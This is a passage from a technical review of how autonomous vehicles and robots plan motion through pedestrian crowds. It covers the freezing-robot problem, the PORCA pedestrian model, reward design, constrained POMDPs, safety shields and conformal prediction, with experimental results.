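DESPOT barely moved in the 2021 driving test, probably because it searched too little. A planner with plenty of computing time can also get stuck if its model of pedestrians is wrong. People in a crowd constantly make room for each other, and a planner whose model leaves this out, like the golf cart's, may rate every way forward as too dangerous.

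### Why a robot freezes in a crowd

*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive moves.

One obvious reason cars may stop too much is uncertainty about where pedestrians will go. The further ahead a planner predicts, the larger the area in which each person might be, and in a crowd these areas soon overlap and cover every path through. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an "uncertainty explosion". If uncertainty were the only cause, better predictions of each person's path would solve the problem.

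Trautman and Krause argue that they would not. In a later doctoral thesis, Trautman considers a robot that knows exactly where everyone will walk. If several people approach shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, so the robot has to go around them all, even though they would have let it through.

Gaps disappear quickly as a crowd gets denser, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose people stand at random with an average of ρ per square metre, and a robot needs a clear strip 1 metre wide and 5 metres long. The chance that a given strip is empty is e^(−5ρ), which is 61 per cent at 0.1 people per square metre, 6 per cent at 0.55 and 0.7 per cent at 1. Knowing everyone's exact position doesn't change these figures. People get through dense crowds because others shift to let them pass, and Trautman concludes that a robot's model has to include this joint avoidance.

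He tested the idea in about 500 runs in a dining hall at Caltech. His planner predicted the paths of the robot and the people together, so that they bent around one another. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* reports that the planner performed about as well as remote human operators at densities near 1 person per square metre. A planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A reactive planner, of a type common in museum tour-guide robots, failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

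The planner without cooperation was less safe because expecting no help from people can also lead to drastic manoeuvres. In one dining-hall run, the robot swerved so widely to make way for people that it hit a wall. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017) describes planners that model people and robot independently as prone to both overcaution and overaggression.

A frozen robot may be following the best policy for its model, in which case it isn't over-conservative in the strict sense used here. It would still wait with more scenarios or a deeper search, so getting it to move requires changing the model.

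### PORCA, a model in which people step aside

In 2018, Luo and colleagues introduced a new pedestrian model for the Singapore planners, PORCA (Pedestrian Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance). It extends ORCA, a method for simulating many moving agents that avoid one another.

ORCA treats each agent as a disc and is based on the velocity obstacle, the set of relative velocities that would lead to a collision within a time τ. For agents A and B at positions p_A and p_B, with radii r_A and r_B, it is

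VO = { v : |p_A + v·t − p_B| < r_A + r_B for some t between 0 and τ }

Suppose a pedestrian with a radius of 0.3 metres and a vehicle with a radius of 0.7 metres are moving straight towards each other, the pedestrian at 1.2 metres per second and the vehicle at 1 metre per second. Their centres are 4 metres apart, which leaves a gap of 3 metres, so they will touch in 3/2.2, or about 1.4, seconds. This is less than a τ of 3 seconds, so their relative velocity is inside the velocity obstacle.

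ORCA then finds u, the smallest change in relative velocity that avoids the collision. Here it is about 0.55 metres per second, mostly sideways. In ORCA each agent is responsible for half of the change, so the pedestrian and the vehicle each adjust their velocity by about 0.27 metres per second. In general, if an agent's share is r, its new velocity v must satisfy

(v − (v_A + r·u)) · n ≥ 0

where v_A is its current velocity and n is the direction that leads out of the velocity obstacle. Every neighbour adds a condition like this. From the velocities that meet all of them, the agent picks the one closest to its preferred velocity, which points at its goal.

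Luo and colleagues found two faults in this as a model of pedestrians. The first is that simulated people freeze too. When two of them meet head-on, both insist on their own direction and slow almost to a stop, whereas real people would keep walking and go round. PORCA therefore adds a second term to the quantity that a pedestrian minimises:

|v − v_pref|² + (1/ϱ) · | |v|² − |v_pref|² |

The second term penalises any speed other than the preferred one, and ϱ is the pedestrian's patience. Patience starts at 1, falls to a minimum of 0.1 while the person is moving at less than a fifth of their preferred speed, and returns to 1 when they get moving again.

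For example, suppose a woman wants to walk at 1.2 metres per second and can either creep forward at 0.2 or walk sideways at full speed. The first term is 1.0 for creeping and 2.88 for the sidestep, so under ORCA she creeps. With the second term and full patience, creeping scores 2.4, which is still lower than 2.88, so she still creeps. Once her patience drops below about 0.74, creeping scores more than 2.88 and she steps aside.

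ORCA also wrongly lets a vehicle dodge sideways like a person, so simulated pedestrians count on this and do too little to get out of its way. PORCA gives the pedestrian more of the responsibility for avoiding a collision when the vehicle is close. The pedestrian's share is 0.5 at 1.5 metres or more and rises linearly to 0.95 at zero distance.

PORCA, with some random noise added, replaces the straight-line walk towards each hidden goal in the POMDP. The simulated pedestrians respond to the car's simulated actions, so the search can find that moving forward slowly will open a gap.

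The reward makes creeping forward worthwhile if the model predicts that people will almost certainly move. The car loses 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for hitting someone at speed v, which is 1,500 at 1 metre per second and just over 500 at a crawl. It loses 1 point for each step it stands still.

### Predicting real pedestrians

Luo and colleagues tested the model on 46 trajectories that they labelled by hand in videos of a campus plaza. Each method predicted a person's path for 3 seconds. A prediction succeeded if its average distance from the true path was less than 0.4 metres.

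| Model | Success rate | Number out of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.521 | 24 |
| Straight to the goal | 0.674 | 31 |
| ORCA | 0.760 | 35 |
| PORCA | 0.804 | 37 |

The counts in the last column are calculated from the rates. PORCA did much better than constant velocity, but its count differs from ORCA's by only two trajectories. That difference is too small to show that the patience term and the changing shares improve predictions. The larger gains came from knowing the goal and from modelling avoidance at all.

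All the models except constant velocity also received each person's true goal, which a planner has to infer. The test therefore measures how well PORCA predicts a path once the goal is known. In one scene, a moving vehicle blocked a pedestrian's path. Both straight-line models predicted a collision. ORCA and PORCA predicted a detour, but only PORCA predicted that the pedestrian would keep up his speed.

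### Three simulated crowds

The driving tests had 300 trials per scene, and each trial was limited to six minutes. In the first two scenes, the vehicle had to drive 16 metres in a straight line, through people standing still in one and people all walking towards it in the other. In the third, 150 people walked to seven goals while the vehicle planned its own path.

The table gives the average travel time in seconds, with the collision rate in brackets. Both averages cover only trials in which the vehicle arrived.

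| Planner | Standing crowd | Oncoming crowd | 150 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 24.2 (0.177) | 34.6 (0.063) | 71.4 (0.033) |
| Distance rule | never arrived | 75.7 (0) | 183.1 (0) |
| Hybrid A* with speed control | not tested | not tested | 50.5 (0.023) |
| POMDP, straight-line walking | 27.3 (0) | 62.6 (0) | 105.2 (0) |
| POMDP, PORCA | 24.2 (0) | 34.6 (0) | 74.4 (0) |

Among the 150 people, the PORCA planner took 74 seconds on average, compared with 105 for the same kind of planner when it assumed that pedestrians walk in straight lines. Neither had a recorded collision. PORCA failed to arrive in about 4 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the other planner. Counting each failed trial as six minutes raises the averages to 85 and 128 seconds.

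Luo and colleagues set the constant-speed vehicle's speed to the PORCA planner's average. That vehicle took about as long as the planner but hit people in all three scenes, so the planner's advantage came from choosing when to speed up or slow down.

The straight-line planner seldom froze completely. It got through the standing crowd in 97 per cent of trials and took only 3 seconds longer than the PORCA planner. The distance rule never got through, because it waits for anyone who is close. The straight-line model slowed the car most in the oncoming crowd, where it nearly doubled the travel time. A planner that predicts people will keep walking into the vehicle's path will wait for them to pass.

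The ride was not especially smooth. In the oncoming crowd, the PORCA planner made three decisions a second and changed speed at nearly every one, about 105 times in 35 seconds. The straight-line planner changed speed 141 times over the same distance.

### Testing a yielding model on people who yield

A serious weakness of these tests is that the simulator also used PORCA to move the pedestrians, so the planner's model of how people react was correct by design, apart from noise and unknown goals. The car relies on people giving way, and the tests included only pedestrians who do. The zero collision rates show that the planner can exploit an accurate model, but not what happens when someone fails to move.

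The changing shares make this more worrying, because the modeled pedestrian does more to avoid the vehicle as it gets closer. The planner therefore relies on pedestrians most when a mistake would do the most harm. In the model, even people who intend to stand still move aside when the vehicle approaches. Someone wearing headphones and facing away would not, and the planner has no hidden variable for whether a person has noticed the vehicle.

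The POMDP could easily include one. If a pedestrian failed to react as the vehicle crept closer, the planner would raise its belief that the person was inattentive and slow down. The vehicle would still need enough room to stop by then. The 2021 test of HyP-DESPOT was more demanding in this respect because only about 30 per cent of its pedestrians were attentive.

Luo and colleagues also drove a real scooter on the campus plaza, at densities of nearly one person per square metre, and report that it avoided pedestrians in every trial. Those people were not following PORCA, so this is better evidence that pedestrians make way. But the scooter's top speed was 1 metre per second, slower than a normal walk, which gave people plenty of time to step away. Luo and colleagues also report only that they ran multiple trials, not how many.

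### Steering as well as braking

A car can also avoid waiting by driving round people, which the golf cart's speed planner couldn't do. *Intention-Aware Navigation in Crowds with Extended-Space POMDP Planning*, by Gupta, Hayes and Sunberg, gives the POMDP planner control of both speed and direction.

The Singapore experiments had suggested that choosing steering as well as speed could save time. In the scene with 150 people, the fastest planner, at 50 seconds, was a version of hybrid A* that chose both. It predicted that everyone would keep a constant velocity and ignored uncertainty, and it hit people. A POMDP planner that steers might keep much of the speed while accounting for uncertainty about pedestrians' goals.

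The obstacle is computation, so Gupta and colleagues limited the planner to 9 actions when the vehicle is stationary and 11 when it is moving. One action, the "sudden brake", stops the vehicle immediately. Even so, the tree is much wider than with three speed actions, and DESPOT needs a default policy for every place the vehicle might reach, not just those along one path.

They solved the second difficulty by computing routes from everywhere to the destination before the drive. In one version, the fast marching method, a simulated wave spreads from the destination around the fixed obstacles. The time T(x) at which it reaches point x satisfies

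1 = F(x) · |∇T(x)|

where F is the wave's speed, set to 1 in free space and 0 inside obstacles. Moving in the direction in which T falls fastest leads from any point to the destination. The other version, a probabilistic roadmap, links random points in free space and stores the shortest route from each. The default policy follows these routes and uses the familiar distance rule for its speed.

The simulations used a 100-metre by 100-metre field, with 100 to 400 pedestrians heading for its four corners. The vehicle could move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The planner had 0.5 seconds per decision, considered the six nearest people and used K = 100. Gupta and colleagues called a trip unsafe if the moving vehicle came within 1 metre of anyone. They ran 100 trials for each setting and compared the new planner with a rebuilt version of the two-part design from 2015.

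The table shows results for the fast marching version. The last two rows come from a further test with a car-like vehicle that has a limited turning angle and a top speed of 4 metres per second. Its default policy simply steers towards the destination.

| Setting | Time, speed only (s) | Time, with steering (s) | Sudden brakes, speed only | Sudden brakes, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open field, 100 people | 77.0 | 64.0 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
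| Open field, 400 people | 115.9 | 90.0 | 0.94 | 1.42 |
| Six small obstacles, 400 people | 114.5 | 90.7 | 0.56 | 1.72 |
| One large obstacle, 400 people | 122.7 | 95.9 | 0.76 | 1.43 |
| Car-like vehicle, 100 people | 53.6 | 36.5 | 1.84 | 0.26 |
| Car-like vehicle, 400 people | 110.4 | 81.1 | 3.98 | 3.54 |

Steering cut the first vehicle's travel time by 11 to 23 per cent, and the steering planner was faster in at least 91 of 100 trials in every setting. Both versions of the default policy worked about equally well. Part of the gain may have come from extra search time, because the steering planner used all 0.5 seconds for the POMDP search, while the older design used 0.15 seconds to find a path and 0.35 for the search.

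No planner had an unsafe trip, but this is weak evidence of safety, because the simulated vehicle could stop instantly from 4 metres per second and a stationary vehicle never counted as unsafe. At the golf cart's ordinary rate of deceleration, stopping from that speed would take 16 metres. The number of sudden brakes is more informative, because each time a real vehicle might not have stopped in time. With 400 people and six small obstacles, the steering planner braked suddenly three times as often as the older design. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the steering planner having only 8 possible changes of direction, compared with 36 for the path planner.

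The crowds were also sparse. Four hundred people in 10,000 square metres is 0.04 per square metre, less than a twentieth of the density on the Singapore plaza. At 0.04 per square metre, by the earlier calculation, a strip of 1 by 5 metres is empty 82 per cent of the time, so a planner that can steer usually has a gap to steer into. The pedestrians never reacted to the vehicle, and the planner didn't model any reaction. The experiment therefore shows that steering reduces waiting where there is free space, but it can't show that steering would be enough in a crowd where gaps open only when people move aside.

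The precomputed routes assume a vehicle that can turn on the spot. Gupta (2024), in *Efficient Continuous Space BeliefMDP Solutions for Navigation and Active Sensing*, replaces them with the solution of a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which gives the best remaining route from every position and heading for a car with a minimum turning radius. He reports that this planner was safe and more efficient than the two-part design in simulation and real-world tests, but gives no figures.

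### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

PORCA models pedestrians' response to a car as a fixed law of motion. But their response depends partly on what they expect the car to do, and those expectations could change as they get used to driverless cars.

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analyses encounters between pedestrians and autonomous cars using the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. He explains in a Planetizen article that pedestrians play a similar game at crosswalks. Today they usually yield even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver may be drunk or not looking. If they know that an autonomous car will stop, they can cross "with impunity", provided the car can see them in time to brake.

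The argument can be put as an inequality. Let B be the value to a pedestrian of not having to wait, L the loss from being hit, and q the probability that the car won't stop. Crossing in front of the car is worthwhile when

q × L < B

If L is a million times B, a pedestrian should wait for a driver who fails to stop once in 10,000 encounters, but walk out in front of a car that fails to stop once in 10 million. Millard-Ball expects this disadvantage of being safer to slow autonomous cars in city traffic and perhaps to discourage people from adopting them.

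This is nearly the reverse of PORCA's assumption that a pedestrian close to the car does up to 95 per cent of the avoiding. Luo and colleagues describe their vehicle as creeping forward to convey its intention, which works only while people think it might not stop. But the planner's large collision penalty makes the car brake if someone stands firm. Once regular users of a plaza learned this, PORCA's assumption could become wrong even though the software had not changed, and the car would again spend its time waiting.

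Millard-Ball's result comes from a theoretical model, so it doesn't show how many people would behave this way. A more recent simulation suggests something similar. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) treats crossing the road as a POMDP for the pedestrian, who can't measure the cars' motion exactly and estimates the distance of nearby vehicles with some error. Every 0.3 seconds, the simulated pedestrian decides whether to stop, walk, run or step back, and then takes about a third of a second to act on the decision. A reinforcement-learning algorithm finds a policy that balances a penalty of 120 points for being hit against a reward of 40 for reaching the other side and a small penalty for time.

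Wang and colleagues first trained this pedestrian in traffic that did not yield to pedestrians, then continued training it in slower, lighter traffic that yielded much more. The pedestrian then hesitated less before crossing, turned back less often, and walked more instead of running or stepping back. The chicken argument predicts these changes, but the speed and density of the traffic changed along with the yielding, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The designers also chose the rewards by hand, and those rewards determine how much risk the pedestrian accepts.

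The same paper reproduces data from a controlled experiment with real people. When cars approached at the same speed, people started to cross earlier if the car stopped 8 metres away than if it stopped 4 metres away. Early braking thus encourages people to go first. A planner that brakes at the slightest doubt may prompt a pedestrian to cross who would otherwise have waited, which then delays the car.

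Impatience also works differently in the two pedestrian models. In PORCA, a person who has waited too long walks round the obstruction, which helps the car. In Wang and colleagues' model, an impatient pedestrian becomes more willing to accept a gap in traffic that they rejected earlier, as real pedestrians do, and so steps out in front of a car. Pedestrians in this model may also start to cross, see danger and retreat. Testing a planner only with PORCA pedestrians would not cover this hesitation at the kerb.

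Wang and colleagues similarly argue that, in testing generally, scripted pedestrians may lead developers to underestimate risks. Vehicles still hit their own simulated pedestrian far more often than they hit real people. The collision rate was 7.5 per cent over 10,000 crossings, compared with 23.3 per cent for the standard walking pedestrian in CARLA, the driving simulator they used. Their model also covers only crosswalks, with one pedestrian at a time.

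### More assertive robotaxis

Commercial robotaxis have faced the same choice between waiting and pressing on. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that cars from Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, used to be extremely polite in San Francisco, letting the other car go first when both reached a stop sign at the same time. By late 2025 they had become noticeably bolder. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand the service in such a busy city, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

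One man told Bindley that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it in a crosswalk. The golf cart in the 2013 campus test waited until the pedestrian was well clear. Waiting like that adds a few seconds each time, which matters much more for a taxi fleet than for an experiment.

Police also stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said that, according to Waymo, its cars are designed to respect the rules of the road and the company had not deliberately made them bend those rules. Her article doesn't explain how the cars plan their movements, and it doesn't connect the change to POMDP planning or to a model in which pedestrians yield.

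Waymo's injury figures have not obviously worsened since then. Waymo (2026) reports 93 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes with pedestrians than human drivers had in the same areas, over more than 220 million miles up to the end of March 2026. The figure up to the end of 2025 was 92 per cent, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). That article also reviews 78 serious crashes that the company reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, a period that includes the time when people noticed the bolder driving. It concludes that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of them.

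These totals combine miles driven before and after the change, so a modest increase in risk could go unnoticed. They also leave out encounters in which a pedestrian had to jump back or the car braked just in time. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. To tell whether assertiveness made close calls more common, Waymo or a regulator would have to compare their rate per mile on the same streets before and after the software change.

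## Keeping safety outside the reward (2019 to 2026)

A planner that adds time and safety into one total trades the risk of hitting someone against time saved. In Luo and colleagues' 2018 planner, a collision at 1 metre per second loses 1,500 points, and standing still loses at most 1 point per step. At three steps a second, a minute's wait loses up to 180 points. Without discounting, the planner should therefore accept up to a 12 per cent chance (180/1,500) of such a collision to avoid a minute's wait. With the discount factor of 0.95 per step from Cai's thesis, an endless wait loses only 20 points, and the acceptable chance of an immediate collision drops to 1.3 per cent.

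These figures are calculated from the reward and don't predict how often the car hits people. The car can usually avoid a long wait at much less risk, and it had no recorded collisions in the 2018 simulations. But if it can save the time only by taking the larger risk, taking that risk has the higher expected reward.

### What other rewards accept

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues made a similar calculation for reward functions from published work on reinforcement learning. They compared a trip that reaches its destination, a trip that crashes halfway, and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions they could analyse scored the crash above staying parked.

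The strictest of the nine rewards came from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 planner with the same collision penalty as Luo and colleagues' planner. A successful 40-metre trip scores about −31, two minutes of standing still scores −120, and a crash halfway through the trip at average speed scores about −2,340. Driving therefore scores better on average than staying parked as long as fewer than 3.8 per cent of trips end in a crash, or about one collision per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the human figure includes only crashes reported to the police, while the reward counts any contact at roughly walking pace.

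Raising the penalty barely helped the scooter when its samples contained no collisions. A higher penalty can also teach a reinforcement-learning system not to move at all, because the system is bad at avoiding crashes early in training. Designers have little outside guidance on how large the penalty should be. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that none of the safety standards it covers defines safety in a form designers could use in a reward.

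Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If we assume for illustration that a passenger's time is worth $30 an hour, saving a minute justifies about a 1 in 23 million risk of killing someone. Many planners still use point values set by hand. *HyPlan* (2025), for example, combines a reward for arriving quickly with heavy penalties for collisions and near misses.

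### An emergency brake behind the planner

The golf cart of 2015 already had one safeguard outside its reward, an emergency brake. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (Schratter, Bouton and colleagues, 2019) studied how such a brake and a POMDP planner work together. The planner could brake at up to 4 metres per second squared. The emergency brake could reach 10, and it took over when a separate prediction put the probability of a collision above 0.5 and there was almost no time left to brake.

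Schratter and colleagues tested the system in simulation at 50 kilometres per hour, on scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme. Adults crossed from either side of the road, and a child stepped out from behind an obstacle. Every crossing would end in a collision if the car did nothing. They added three scenarios in which the car didn't need to brake. In two, a pedestrian passed 0.9 metres to one side, and in the third there was an obstacle with nobody behind it.

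| | Emergency brake only | POMDP planner only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Emergency stops | 24 | 0 | 4 |
| Mean speed (km/h) | 43.5 | 30.2 | 32.7 |
| Mean acceleration (m/s²) | −8.6 | −3.1 | −3.2 |

The emergency brake alone could not prevent every collision. With delays of 0.2 seconds in tracking and 0.2 seconds in the brakes, a car at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 15 metres to stop, even at full braking, so it can't stop for a child who appears 10 metres ahead. The planner avoided these collisions by slowing the car before any pedestrian came into view. Adding the emergency brake to the planner raised the mean speed by 8 per cent without causing a collision, because the car could rely on harder braking in rare emergencies.

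Schratter and colleagues also varied the reward for speed, the penalty for changing speed, and the model's probability that a pedestrian would appear. The results ranged from a cautious car that never needed its emergency brake to a faster one that always needed it to avoid collisions. They then chose the settings with no collisions and the highest mean speed. The two zeros in the top row therefore partly result from this selection, and the same settings might do worse in scenarios outside the test set.

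A reward that suits a car with an emergency brake can be dangerous in a car without one. With the brake switched off and the planner's settings unchanged, the car approached the obstacle too fast and could not slow down enough for the child. The separate brake had made the planner more aggressive, so the car's safety depended partly on the brake working.

### Pedestrians behind obstacles

In the pavement example, the man is visible but his destination is unknown. Schratter and colleagues' planner also uses a belief when it is unknown whether there is a pedestrian at all. When an obstacle blocks the view, the belief spreads evenly over all the positions behind it. Some of those positions would lead to a collision at the current speed, so the planner slows the car. If a pedestrian comes into view, the belief quickly concentrates on that person's position.

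The assumed probability that someone will appear strongly affects the driving. A higher value made the car slower and reduced both collisions and emergency stops. Because this probability is part of the model, not the reward, a designer could set a sensible collision penalty and still produce a car that drives recklessly or timidly by misjudging how often people step out from behind parked vans.

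The planner slowed unnecessarily for the empty obstacle and for the pedestrians passing to one side, while the emergency brake, when used alone, didn't react to any of them. Because the planner computed its policy in advance with the QMDP approximation, it also gave no value to the better view the car would get by approaching slowly.

### A cap on collisions

A constrained POMDP keeps two totals instead of one. The reward R covers speed and comfort, and a separate cost C could be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The planner looks for the policy π that solves

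max V_R(b₀) subject to V_C(b₀) ≤ ĉ

where V_R and V_C are the expected discounted totals of reward and cost, and ĉ is the cap. With this cost, the cap is roughly a limit on the probability of a collision. If ĉ is 0.001 and accelerating past a pedestrian has a 0.01 chance of ending in a collision, the car can't adopt that as its fixed plan, however much time it would save.

Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent*, solve this with a tree search that maximises

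V_R(b₀) − λ(V_C(b₀) − ĉ)

The algorithm sets the multiplier λ, which acts as a collision penalty. After each simulated run, it raises λ if the estimated cost is above the cap and lowers it if the cost is below. The designer chooses an acceptable risk and doesn't have to guess which penalty will produce it.

They compared this with tuning a penalty by hand, running 100 simulations of an ordinary planner for each of many fixed penalties. In the test problem, a robot must move towards a light to find out where it is, without going over a cliff just beyond. The constrained planner stayed within its cap and earned more reward than the ordinary planner did at a similar cost. None of their three test problems involved pedestrians, so the results support the method in general but not yet its use for driving in crowds.

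A cap on average cost still allows single runs to exceed it. The algorithm may choose between actions at random, so in the example above it could accelerate one time in ten and stay within the cap. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024) reports a version of the tiger game in which the average cost was 0.66, below the cap of 0.9, but 59 per cent of runs exceeded the cap.

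They attribute part of the problem to using one λ for the whole tree, since a dangerous branch needs a higher value than a safe one. Giving each node its own λ cut the share of runs over the cap to 27 per cent, but the average reward dropped from −4.8 to −16.2. In the problem with the cliff, the share fell from 10 to 2 per cent with little change in reward. The difference between capping the average and capping each run matters most for costs that build up during a trip, such as near misses. A collision either happens or doesn't, so a cap on its average is also a cap on its probability. For cumulative costs, *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) constrains the distribution of outcomes instead of the average, for example through CVaR.

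The period a cap covers matters as much as its size. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) limits the total collision probability over a planning horizon and lets the planner accept more of that risk at the steps that need it. If the cap were 0.1 per cent over a 30-second horizon, a car that reached it in every 30-second period would have about an 11 per cent chance of a collision in an hour.

### When the cap relies on the same samples

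Moving collisions out of the reward doesn't help the planner find them. If none of its 100 scenarios contains a collision, the estimated risk is zero and accelerating appears to meet any cap. A single collision raises the estimate to 0.01, which exceeds a cap of 0.005 as well as one of 0.001, so tightening the cap from 0.005 to 0.001 has no effect. To be 95 per cent sure that the risk is below 0.001, a planner needs about 3,000 independent scenarios without a collision.

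Jamgochian and colleagues acknowledge that their method is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint only in the limit of a long search, and that it can miss high-cost branches. The cost estimates can also be too high, because a tree search tries bad actions as well as good ones, and averaging their costs makes a sensible first move look dangerous. In the cliff problem, a safe medium step had an estimated cost of 0.32. Propagating only the cost of the safest next action up the tree reduced this to zero. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) considers this mixing of good and bad actions harmful to online planning under a safety constraint.

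A planner with a cap can use importance sampling too. Another solution is to estimate the risk separately from the search.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, do this for a car approaching an intersection where pedestrians may be hidden. They simulate many drives from a given position and speed. The simulated car follows its ordinary controller until a pedestrian comes into view, then brakes hard. The share of drives without a collision estimates Ψ, the probability of staying safe over a set period. In principle, these simulations could run before the trip, when there is time for many thousands of them. During the drive, the car may take only actions that satisfy

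expected rate of change of Ψ ≥ −η(Ψ − (1 − ε))

where ε is the tolerated risk and η is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.01 and η is 0.2. If Ψ is 0.995, it may fall by at most 0.001 per second. If it is 0.98, below the target of 0.99, the car must act so that it rises by at least 0.002 per second.

Wang and colleagues allow some risk because requiring certainty might force the car to wait until it could see the whole hidden area. They tested the method in the CARLA simulator and report a better balance between safety and progress than with existing methods. Their proof assumes the car starts in a safe enough state, and the result depends on a model of when pedestrians appear and how they walk.

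### Forbidding unsafe actions

A shield removes any action that could lead to an unsafe state, whatever the action's benefits, and the planner chooses among the rest. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) added shields to POMCP in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*. Before the drive, they compute a "winning region", the sets of possible states from which some policy is certain to avoid every unsafe state and still reach the goal. This computation depends on which states are possible, but not on how probable they are.

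In their example, a robot moves through a grid on slippery ground. It usually advances one square, but with probability 0.2 it advances two. Its belief places it in the second or third square of a row, and there is an obstacle in the fifth. Moving forward from the third square could take it into the obstacle, so the shield removes that action. Without the shield, POMCP hit the obstacle in one run. It earned 1,000 points for arriving and lost 1 per step and only 5 per collision, so a collision was worth accepting if it saved more than five steps.

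The shield can check actions either at the root of the search tree only or throughout the simulations. Checking throughout generally led to higher rewards, because the planner no longer based its estimates on futures that the shield would forbid. The safety proof depends on the sample of states that POMCP uses to represent its belief. If an unsafe possibility is missing from the sample, the shield can't react to it.

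These obstacles never moved. With pedestrians, a shield that forbids every possible collision can stop the car altogether, causing the freezing problem again. A person moving at 2 metres per second, the top speed in Schratter and colleagues' model, could cover 6 metres in any direction during the three seconds the 2015 golf cart took to stop from its top speed. A strict shield would therefore allow top speed only if nobody was within about 6 metres of the place where the cart would stop. If people stand at random with a density of 0.04 per square metre, as in the sparse simulated crowds described earlier, a circle of that radius is empty only about 1 per cent of the time. In a crowd with one person per square metre, the cart could hardly move.

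*Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (2025) takes the usual approach of tolerating a small probability of breaking the rule, because covering every possible movement makes decisions too conservative. The shield then needs a smaller region that contains most actual pedestrian movements.

### Error bands that follow the crowd

Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, get this region from the recent mistakes of a prediction system. A neural network predicts each pedestrian's next three positions. The planner records how far off its last 30 predictions were and draws a circle around each new prediction. The radius of the circle is the m-th smallest of those 30 errors, where

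m = 31 × (1 − λ), rounded up

Here λ is a running setting, unrelated to the multiplier in the constrained planner. It changes after every step:

λ ← λ + 0.0008 × (0.05 − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the pedestrian ended up outside the previous circle and 0 otherwise. The 0.05 is the tolerated failure rate. Misses lower λ and tend to make the circles larger, while a long run of good predictions makes them smaller. In their worked example, λ is 0.0495 before a successful prediction and 0.04954 after it. The radius is then the largest of the 30 errors, 0.736 grid squares for one step ahead. For two steps ahead it is 1.329. At this learning rate λ moves very slowly, so most of the adjustment comes from new errors replacing old ones.

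The shield treats each circle, plus a safety buffer of half a square, as off limits for the next three steps. Sheng and colleagues tested it on grids where the pedestrians followed real tracks recorded in three places. The table shows averages over 100 runs in the most crowded setting for each recording. Safety is the share of time the robot stayed outside every pedestrian's buffer.

| Recording | Pedestrians | Safety, no shield | Safety, shield only | Safety, shield and error bands | Travel time, no shield (s) | Travel time, shield and error bands (s) |
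|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 65 | 87.2% | 94.3% | 96.7% | 21.2 | 22.6 |
| Hotel | 55 | 92.1% | 95.7% | 98.2% | 20.2 | 20.3 |
| GC | 200 | 89.5% | 93.1% | 95.1% | 39.6 | 74.3 |

With the error bands, safety was above the 95 per cent target in all nine settings tested. The shield alone provided more than half of the improvement in each row. Computation time rose modestly, from 0.28 to 0.35 seconds per decision.

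In the densest crowd, though, the average trip took almost twice as long with the full shield, 74.3 seconds instead of 39.6. The robot spent 4.9 per cent of that time too close to someone, down from 10.5 per cent, but this only reduced the time per trip from about 4.2 seconds to 3.6. In the ETH recording, by the same calculation, the time fell from 2.7 seconds to 0.7, with hardly any delay.

This is the best evidence here that a shield can work among people who move as real pedestrians do, but the tests differ considerably from driving a car through a crowd. The recorded pedestrians could not react to the robot, which moved one or two squares at a time. The planner also modeled uncertainty about the robot's own position, not about pedestrians' goals, and the network predicted one path for each person. If someone is equally likely to go left or right, a circle around one predicted path has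 to be large enough to include the other.

The 95 per cent guarantee assumes that the planner's sampled beliefs are accurate, and it is an average over time, not a guarantee that each pedestrian is safe 95 per cent of the time. If one person in 20 turns abruptly and the network always mispredicts that person, the circles can still contain 95 per cent of all movements. They would then miss the people most likely to step in front of the vehicle.

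The circles grow after bad predictions, which helps if people nearby keep behaving unpredictably. But they grow only after the first miss, and a single abrupt turn may be the only warning. A designer can also set a lower failure rate, but that requires more data. With 30 past errors, the method can't give a finite circle for a failure rate below about 3 per cent, and a rate of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999 past errors. Separate circles for children, or for people looking at their phones, would make the guarantee more specific if the car could recognise these groups and had enough past errors for each.

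## Faster search and learned guidance (2019 to 2026)

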